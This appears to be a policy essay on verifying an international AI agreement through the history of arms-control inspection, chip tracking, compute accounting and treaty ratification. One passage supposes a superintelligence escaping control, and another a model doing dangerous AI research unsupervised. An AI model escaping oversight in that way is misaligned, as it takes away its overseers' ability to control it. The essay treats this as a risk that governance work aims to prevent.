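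Britain refused intrusive inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want anyone to know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and British ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw the stocks. The Americans worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

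Coe and Vaynman found little sign in conference transcripts or internal British and American discussions that governments decided which weapons to limit, including battleships, based on whether they were offensive. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The powers could have avoided the difficulty by banning all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military, an option Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote but leave out of their model. Violations would have been easy to spot without inspectors, but every economy would have lost its lorries and tractors. MIRI's draft agreement for AI similarly limits large training runs whatever their purpose, so nobody has to work out whether a model is for customers or for the army, but members give up the commercial value of the models they don't train.

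### SALT I and the satellites

Both superpowers recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. A CIA report from 1951 said that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". It also compared how much each side would learn by accident. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the UN that inspectors who visited military sites before disarmament was complete might misuse what they saw, and suggested expanding inspection as disarmament progressed.

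The two governments also disagreed about how inspection fitted into disarmament as a whole. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Verification*, their first important argument on the subject, in 1946, was about how controls would relate to the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, and the amount of inspection came up later.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections on each side's territory. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately had doubts too. The officials decided that inspecting production facilities would not be in the American interest, but that they could not verify Soviet compliance without more observation.

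The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a 1972 agreement that used no inspectors. By then the Americans trusted their spy satellites to reveal a serious violation. The satellites could reliably detect silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

The comparison is imperfect because a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse. By 1972 it had largely caught up. Satellites made it possible to check the later agreement, but the Soviet Union also had other reasons to accept it. One drawback of limiting launchers was that each side could still put several warheads on a single missile, and both did so on a large scale.

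### How inspection became acceptable in the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites were not enough to verify this, because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any facility connected with missiles. The Soviets thought these inspections would be used to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

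Americans then began to consider what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States, including stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets demand to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all, and the United States could not accept the intrusive inspections it had demanded for years.

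From 1986 the Americans worked on narrower inspections, with permanent monitoring at the gates of one production facility. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray sensor that measured the second stage through the canister. Inspectors could then tell the missiles apart without opening the canister. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the checks good enough. In the worked example's terms, the sensor raised the chance of detection without giving inspectors more access.

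Even so, the two sides were still disputing verification in the last weeks, after they had settled the limits. Soviet officials later complained that the sensor was recording images a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

The Soviet position changed for a different reason. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would let outsiders "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the divisions there were. The politicians overruled him. They had come to believe the armed forces were protecting their own reputation more than the country's security. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed inspections more intrusive than the Americans wanted, although part of the offer was probably a bluff.

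Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case of both sides deciding that the trade-off was mild. But the condition of the Soviet army was the same secret before and after the decision, while the authority to say whether it mattered had passed to different people in Moscow. Researchers who judge the severity of a trade-off by what leaders believed can explain almost any agreement afterwards by saying that the leaders had come to think it mild. The American sensor is stronger evidence because it changed what inspectors would see.

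Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in the three settings (Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in some of the largest arms races in history, but the figure is the total cost of those races and doesn't measure how much money better inspection methods would have saved.

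### Commercial secrets and biological weapons

Inspections can put non-military secrets at risk. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no means of assuring members that the others comply. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* notes that the Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret programmes while belonging to it. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would include declarations and visits to laboratories and factories.

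The United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol, a 218-page text, after six and a half years of negotiations. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations on 25 July 2001 that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. His speech, published in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), explains how much a visitor could learn from an ordinary factory. Production capacity reveals the size of a firm's market, and the arrangement of the equipment can reveal why the factory is efficient. The protocol's safeguards would let a firm conceal such details, but rivals might then accuse it of hiding weapons work.

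Legislators shared this concern. They wrote in a 1999 US bill that a single bacterial strain could represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars (quoted in Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2016).

Mahley also argued that inspection would not work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. His government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce "useful, accurate, or complete information". In the worked example, this would put the floor above 100%. Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't cover this objection because it assumes that enough access would always reveal cheating. The objection applies to any activity that small teams can carry out in ordinary buildings. Mahley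 said chemical weapons were different because their ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants.

It is hard to say how much commercial secrecy mattered compared with military secrecy. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant and therefore the most to lose. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet biological programme which concludes that the United States gave up inspections mainly to protect its own biodefence work. Mahley also said that one delegation asked to delete the protections for business information because only "a few advanced countries" cared about it. States with leading industries had more to hide, and the same would be true in AI.

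The change of president may have mattered too. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the text. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for Clinton, replied that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

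The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Its members have been discussing compliance and verification again, and after a session in August 2026 they had five negotiating days left to complete a report for their 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). In the quarter of a century since the protocol failed, biotechnology has become cheaper and more widespread.

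### Is domestic politics the main obstacle?

Some scholars blame domestic politics more than inspection itself. Arms control had disappointed its supporters as much as its critics, and in *Politics over Promise* Miller discusses the "domestic impediments to arms control". In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), Gallagher examines why governments agreed on verification for some accords and not others. Coe and Vaynman count her later work among studies that treat domestic politics as the most serious obstacle. On this view, a government fails to reach a deal because its own legislators, generals and officials can't agree on what they would accept.

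Coe and Vaynman reply that these quarrels are bitter only because the trade-off is severe. American hawks thought that the Soviets were likely to cheat and that cheating would be dangerous, so they demanded very thorough inspection, while doves would settle for less. If inspection had revealed only whether each side was complying, both superpowers could have accepted as much of it as the hawks wanted, which would have ended the argument.

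This is a good reply to opponents who sincerely fear cheating, but some opponents don't want a deal on any terms and can ask for impossible inspections to prevent one. Better methods will not satisfy them. Coe and Vaynman's appendix records that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and look unreasonable. The dispute over what Clinton would have done in 2001 also suggests that two administrations could decide differently given the same secrets and the same text.

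Domestic politics and the trade-off probably make each other worse. A real risk to secrets gives opponents of inspection a credible argument, and they have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. Governments that want an AI agreement would therefore need both inspection methods that reveal less and leaders willing to overrule agencies that object to any inspection, as the Politburo did in 1986.

### What makes inspection easier to accept

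Negotiators can reduce the trade-off by choosing what to limit. Plants that produce fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are typically large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is a small, quick job that a state could do at many military bases. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing the material to need much less intrusive inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran likewise required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a gap, but Coe and Vaynman respond that Iran might have found a deal without it too dangerous to sign.

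A state's willingness to accept inspection also depends on how open the state is and what else happens at the site. Inspecting a civilian firm in a country with a free press reveals little that a rival could not already learn, while inspecting a military factory in a secretive state may expose corruption, shortages or disloyal officers. Two open societies should therefore find it easier to reach a deal than an open society and a closed one, which would make an agreement between the United States and China more difficult.

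A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating honestly and to keep spies off its staff. UNSCOM, a UN body, could not keep spies out, and any government asked to admit AI inspectors would know that.

Better sensors can reduce the need for inspectors, as satellites did for SALT I, but better analysis may also make access more dangerous. An article in War on the Rocks about monitoring frontier AI in the United States and China points out that AI tools make it easier both to detect violations and to infer other secrets from the same data. A camera feed that seems harmless when a government agrees to it could reveal much more a few years later, so a state might reasonably refuse access today because of what its rival's future models will be able to infer from the recordings.

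## Inspecting AI data centres: what research can solve and what needs consent

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would require governments to open many more sites to inspection than the few where companies train the largest models. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent would be monitored, and some single servers exceed that threshold. The table lists the agreement's main demands and what else a rival might learn from each.

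| Demand | Main terms | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | Location, type, number and serial numbers for every larger cluster, within 120 days and then every 90 days | How much computing power the armed forces and spy agencies have, and where to attack it |
| No more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Owners move larger clusters to declared sites; governments give 14 days' notice of chip transfers | Companies' plans for expansion |
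| Continuing access for inspectors | Cameras, power and network measurements, reruns of declared work | Model weights, algorithms, customers' data |
| Approval of medium-sized training runs | Officials see all the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors must both agree | Training methods and private data |
| Challenge inspections | Entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | Anything else in the building, such as weapons research |
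| Interviews with researchers | American and Chinese officials ask the questions; auditors work inside some organisations | Unpublished ideas, and which researchers a spy agency might recruit |

The most valuable of these secrets is probably a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts weights, algorithms and users' data among the industry's most sensitive information. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices from a training site. But an inspector can still remember an algorithm, because a good idea may take only a few lines to write down.

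The body that coordinates inspections would also have to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company seeking approval for a medium-sized run would therefore reveal its code and data to two foreign governments. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis.

Military and intelligence sites would have more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners than other sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that the agencies that own these sites may not want any monitoring, and that other members may find the exception unfair. The exception would also give a government that planned to cheat an obvious place for the forbidden work.

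Challenge inspections are meant to catch secret sites, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China, the two countries most able to build a dangerous AI. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. France, without a seat on the AI agreement's council, would have no veto and would have to open a suspected site within a day. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even with that stronger rule, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

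### Why AI may be harder to inspect than missiles

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two scales. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating.

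The second scale is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology will see many things that the agreement does not cover. Poor distinguishability raises the previous section's floor on access, and high integration lowers the ceiling.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | Agreements with limited inspection or none (warships, aircraft) |
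| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspection (nuclear fuel plants) | The "dead zone" (satellites from the 1970s, drones, cyber weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, some of which moved between categories. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. In earlier work, Vaynman and Coe credited better spy satellites for the 1972 agreement. Satellites improved in the same years that missiles and space rockets became more distinct, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

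The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 but failed to reach an agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not work out how to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk".

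Nuclear fuel plants are just as ambiguous, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But they are separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so an inspection reveals little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage. They mentioned no wider military risk and recognised that inspection could reassure Moscow.

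Vaynman and Volpe place AI at the bad end of both scales. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from the outside, with any evidence of its purpose hidden in its code. AI is also likely to be used in so many products and weapons that access to one algorithm could give insight into others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable test can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm.

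This argument is strong against a treaty that bans only military AI, but weaker against MIRI's limit, which covers large training runs for any purpose. Inspectors would mainly have to tell training a new model from running an old one. With current methods, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together.

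Separating AI chips from other computers, as Scher and colleagues propose, would also reduce what inspectors see by accident. With both changes, AI data centres would be more like nuclear fuel plants, although the chips would still hold customers' data.

The comparison works only while existing models are safe to run. If a model can do dangerous AI research by itself, inspectors have to know what it is working on, which could mean reading what its users ask it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the development of superintelligence much this way. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the longer governments wait, the more AI belongs in the dead zone.

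The historical evidence for the dead zone is also fairly limited, because Vaynman and Volpe found only five technologies in it. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Germs can infect the side that releases them, which may help explain the exception. If so, fear of losing control of AI might also produce an agreement, but perhaps one that nobody can verify.

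As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. They accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be too late for a superintelligence that had escaped control.

### What better methods can do

Scher and Thiergart propose using inspectors in place of technology that isn't ready, but better technology can reduce how much access governments must grant.

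One example is checking a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and an auditor's guided video tour of a data centre as relatively invasive. But the timing method is new, and it relies on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

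Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do it:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three that rely on people could start fairly soon. A determined state could probably get around the other three until much more research is done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors do not have to monitor each chip.

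Inspectors would use the sensors to estimate a site's total computation from its power use, then check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. They could rerun samples of that work on a small cluster that both sides trust. The site would pass if the computation left unaccounted for was too little for a forbidden run.

Small errors in accounting for compute matter when the limit is low. A site with 10,000 H100s performs about 5 × 10^18 useful operations per second. If inspectors can't account for 5% of those operations, the site could secretly reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 46 days. Reaching a limit ten times higher would take well over a year. A stricter limit therefore requires either better instruments or more intrusive inspections.

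All this helps only at sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its large cooling equipment if nobody is hiding it. A site with 1,000 could reach MIRI's limit in about 23 days, and its coolers are like those of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 could fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of the world's 20 million AI chips may be unaccounted for, which would be enough to supply such sites.

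Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones. The cheater would use a hidden site, so the real detection rate would be 30%, even if inspectors could catch 99% of forbidden runs at declared sites. Whistleblowers and spies may find some hidden sites, but confirming a suspicion often means entering an undeclared building, which requires a government's consent.

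### What governments still have to decide

Researchers who study verification generally state what their work leaves out. Scher and Thiergart assume political will and leave enforcement aside. Baker and colleagues examine methods of checking, but not which organisations should use them or how to penalise or stop a violator. Koopmanschap and Barten write that "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions are not assessed". They also leave open who would run the inspections, what would trigger a response to a violation, and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

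A plan that relies on this research still has to answer the political questions.

| Question | What research can contribute | What governments must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Devices that both sides can examine and trust | Whether to use rivals, neutral officials or both |
| What may inspectors see? | Ways to confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it | Which sites and secrets are off limits |
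| Has someone cheated? | Evidence, with an error rate | How much evidence amounts to a breach |
| What happens next? | Early warning, and perhaps a means of switching chips off | Who acts, and whether the accused can block it |

Deciding what counts as a breach would be difficult even with good instruments. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks in a country each year, and only one covers a forbidden run. A method that catches 90% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones would raise about 21 alarms, at most one of them real. That is more than the 20 challenge inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows in each country. Research could lower the error rate, but governments would still have to decide how suspicious a result must be before they accuse a nuclear-armed rival.

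States would also need to agree on who responds to violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports apparent violations mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agreement that copied this system could do little about a violation by either of them. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could count as evidence of cheating. That would discourage obstruction but be unfair to a state that was only protecting its secrets.

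*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the tensions over privacy and sovereignty "cannot be resolved through better engineering alone". It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with states' consent and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation of chips among the methods their proposed agreement might use. A government might let foreigners inspect its data centres but not shut them down, and it might worry that hackers or a hostile ally would gain access to the shutdown mechanism.

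Asking for too much control can also backfire. Finke argues that governments' views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change quickly, so they will want a plausible way out of any agreement. If an agreement leaves them too little sovereignty, they become more likely to violate it. Domestic law may also restrict what governments can offer, since many of these sites are private and American inspectors would face constitutional limits on searches.

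Citizens also have reason to be wary. A government that wanted to intimidate AI researchers could use a system designed to interview them and track their jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could use verification tools for harm, and that research on these tools could help people evade them.

### Can good verification bring states to the table?

Technical work does not have to wait for politicians. Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could be "a catalyst for international agreements". Koopmanschap and Barten give one reason: if inspectors can check what chips are doing, owners can keep using them for permitted work instead of shutting them down. The agreement then costs less, so governments should be more willing to accept it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western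 researchers, also expect verification to widen the scope for cooperation.

The history of nuclear test bans gives this view some support. The superpowers' 1963 treaty left out underground tests because these were much harder to detect than tests elsewhere. Verification technology also helped make later agreements possible, with satellites used for the 1972 missile agreement and an X-ray sensor for the INF Treaty, although political changes helped in both cases.

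The later history of test bans is less encouraging. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also covers underground tests, and its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's. The United States and China signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it. Good verification seems to help governments reach a deal they already want, and it removes one excuse for refusing.

*The Closing Window* (2026) says that major powers need a minimum level of trust before they can agree to mutual verification, and suggests that they begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are. This would reveal little, since satellites can usually find the largest ones anyway.

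Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have taken a public position in 2025 or 2026 on admitting foreign inspectors to AI data centres. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), on the September summit, does not mention inspection, and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no published verification method.

The two governments have been more open about tracking chips, and they disagree about it. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. The same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Checking locations by timing signals may technically be one of the least intrusive methods, but China is unlikely to trust it if the United States designs the chips and introduces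 the checks to enforce export controls.

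## Approval at home and staying bound

Once two governments agree on limits and inspections, each has to get the terms accepted at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other at one level and with their own legislators, officials, companies and voters at the other. A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that enough of these domestic groups would accept, and a deal is possible only where the two leaders' win-sets overlap.

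Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are deciding how many surprise inspections a year each country must allow, and China's leaders would accept at most 12. A bare majority of American senators would approve a deal with at least 8, but two-thirds of them would approve only if it had at least 16. Any number from 8 to 12 would work if the agreement needs only a majority, but no number would work if it needs two-thirds, even though both governments want a deal.

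A small win-set can also be useful in bargaining. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. An American president could cite the Senate in the same way when negotiating with China. But the senators' demands could rise until China would reject any treaty that met them.

Putnam distinguishes leaders who choose to break a promise from leaders who can't deliver what they promised. China could protect itself against a failed US Senate vote by waiting for the result before limiting its own AI development, but it would be harder to protect itself against a later Congress that refused to pay for inspections.

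Domestic disagreement sometimes makes an international agreement easier to reach. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, let other governments push him into a stimulus that he privately favoured but probably could not have got past his own finance ministry. Putnam found that minorities in the American and Japanese governments also wanted what foreigners were demanding. American officials who already want to regulate AI companies might likewise welcome a Chinese demand for regulation.

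### Four ways for the United States to commit itself

The US Constitution describes only one way of making an international agreement, but presidents use several. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains what each requires.

| Route | Who must approve | What it could do about AI | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Commit the country to limits and inspections, though rules for companies would probably need a separate law | Alone, in modern practice, after any notice period |
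| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | The same, and one law could both approve the deal and bind companies | Probably alone, unless the law restricts withdrawal |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | Nobody else | Set up incident alerts, exchange test methods, restrain some government projects | Alone |
| Non-binding commitment | Nobody else | Announce shared aims, or restraint under existing laws | Alone, at any time, without breaking international law |

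If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions that the president must accept before ratifying. Even then, many treaty provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A president might win 67 votes for an AI treaty and still need the House of Representatives to approve such a law before a court could punish a company for a training run that the treaty prohibits.

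The second route avoids the two-thirds rule, although most bills need 60 senators to end debate. The United States used it to join the North American Free Trade Agreement and to approve the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers, which passed 88–2 in the Senate and 329–7 in the House.

The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section bars the government from agreeing to limit "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation. A cap on commercial training runs might fall outside that rule, but the rule would probably apply to a cap that covered military laboratories. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress could authorise even substantial changes to an arms control treaty without a two-thirds Senate vote. The Senate disagrees,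 and when it approved several arms treaties it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. No court has decided which agreements must take which form, so opponents of an AI deal could challenge how it was approved as well as its terms.

Presidents have made serious agreements on their own authority, including the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. But that authority would not let a president forbid a company to train a model, which needs a basis in law. Some scholars argue that a president can conclude a binding agreement if existing laws allow the government to carry it out and Congress has not objected. A president could try this with export controls on chips. Mulligan reports that critics consider this approach a breach of the separation of powers.

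Recent presidents have made trade deals without Congress's advance approval. The Congressional Research Service lists deals with Japan and Taiwan in 2023, and with Britain and the European Union in 2025. But these were all with friendly governments. Congress would probably object much more to an agreement with China that restrained American technology.

The understandings on AI that the United States and China reached in 2026 appear to be non-binding. Since September 2023, the US government has had to report significant non-binding commitments to Congress. The rule exempts commitments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so legislators may never see the details of an understanding about military AI.

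### What the Senate has approved and refused

In July 1997, during negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the US Senate passed a nonbinding resolution by 95–0. The senators opposed signing any agreement that limited the emissions of developed countries without also limiting those of developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The final protocol set no limits for developing countries, including China, and the Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. An AI agreement that restricted China equally would meet the first of the Senate's conditions, but a halt to large training runs might well harm the economy enough to fail the second.

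Three months before that resolution, the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention 74–26. Opponents complained that hostile states would stay outside it or cheat, and that inspections would burden American firms. The main chemical manufacturers' association supported the convention, partly because members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that didn't join. A Democratic president could therefore get the treaty through a Republican Senate, though only with 28 conditions attached.

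In October 1999, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty failed to win even a simple majority in the U.S. Senate, losing 48 to 51. Its opponents doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them or that monitors would detect small or concealed tests. The schedule also hurt the treaty. Republican leaders allowed less than two weeks between setting the vote and holding it, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a postponement.

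American approval alone would not have brought the test ban into force, because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first. Nine have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, including the United States, China and Russia. If each state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is about 10%, compared with 77% for a list of five. An AI agreement should therefore require as few ratifications as possible, although with a short list it may take effect while other capable states are still free to race.

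The US Senate approved the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, by 71–26 in December 2010. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. About a third of the Republicans who voted supported it, and President Obama had to agree to a major modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal to get their votes.

### The price of a senator's support

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why some presidents have to give up more than others to get the same kind of treaty ratified. In their model, the president knows whether the rival is likely to comply, but most senators do not. A president who wants to cut weapons in any case might sign even a bad deal, so the signature doesn't reassure doubtful senators, who look instead to a hawkish colleague who knows the subject.

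The president can win that colleague's endorsement with concessions, usually more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows about the concessions, because a hawk would demand much more to endorse a dangerous deal. President Carter came close to such a bargain over the second strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Then a series of crises worsened American opinion of the Soviets, the hawks' demands grew too large, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate in 1980.

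The record broadly fits the model. Of the major arms treaties that Kreps and colleagues list, none that a Republican president signed drew more than six opposing votes. But there are few such treaties, and most date from a less divided period in American politics.

For AI, a president's known views before the deal would matter most. A president who had long campaigned to regulate AI companies might have trouble convincing sceptics that China would comply, while one who had opposed regulation, as Trump has, would be more persuasive. If Trump accepted a cap on training runs, many Republicans would probably take it as evidence that the danger was real and the terms were sound.

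Concessions made to win Senate votes could alarm the other country. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama offered more defence spending in exchange for votes. But if hawkish senators asked for large new data centres for the armed forces, China might reasonably conclude that the United States planned to break the limit.

### How approval can weaken inspection

Legislators can also approve an agreement but limit the inspections it provides for. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, but the 1998 law Congress passed to carry it out lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The Senate's conditions for ratification also forbid inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad.

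Each change reassured someone whose vote or cooperation the government needed. But any other member can claim the same exceptions, and then no one can count on a surprise inspection where it matters most. If Congress added such a clause to an AI agreement, China would surely want one too, and the data centres that worried each side most would be the most likely to stay closed to inspectors.

American law also protects private premises. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business whose owner refuses them. For routine inspections, a judge can issue an administrative warrant if the visit follows a reasonable general plan. The Senate set a stricter rule for surprise inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the owner refuses, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe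 a search will find evidence of a crime.

This would be hard to reconcile with the 24-hour deadline for entering suspected sites in MIRI's draft agreement. The evidence might come from a spy or a satellite, and the agency that collected it might not want to show it to a judge. A foreign government's suspicion would probably not be enough.

Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of owning a large cluster of AI chips. It could also try to treat AI as a closely regulated industry, in which inspectors may sometimes enter without a warrant. But in 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Owners might claim compensation if an inspection exposed their trade secrets, which American law can treat as property.

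Inspections are still possible, but they take time to start. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and inspections of American commercial plants did not begin until 2000. MIRI's draft agreement allows 120 days to register every large cluster.

### Who decides in China and the European Union

Formally, China's State Council, its cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. In practice, the Communist Party's top leaders, above all Xi Jinping, decide beforehand. The Chinese government has said that it submitted the test ban to the legislature, which has never approved it. Since the legislature does not defy the party, the leadership is most likely waiting for the United States.

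Xi may still have domestic groups to satisfy. Putnam points out that ratification need not be democratic, citing the Japanese armed forces' special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. In China, the military, the security services and the ministries that promote Chinese technology would all have views on foreign inspectors. Outsiders can rarely see these arguments, so an American negotiator may not know which objections are real.

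In *No Losers*, Perkovich thinks an autocrat may be freer than an American president to compromise, because domestic opponents can't punish him as easily. But the outcome then depends on the judgment of one man and a small group around him. Perkovich doubts that such leaders will favour restraint if they hear only from senior officers, and wants them to consult other experts too.

China's leaders could also discard an agreement without a vote or formal withdrawal. Under a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would remain unchanged for 50 years. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document with no practical significance. The Communist Party's next congress is due in 2027, and any successor to Xi could dismiss an AI agreement in the same way.

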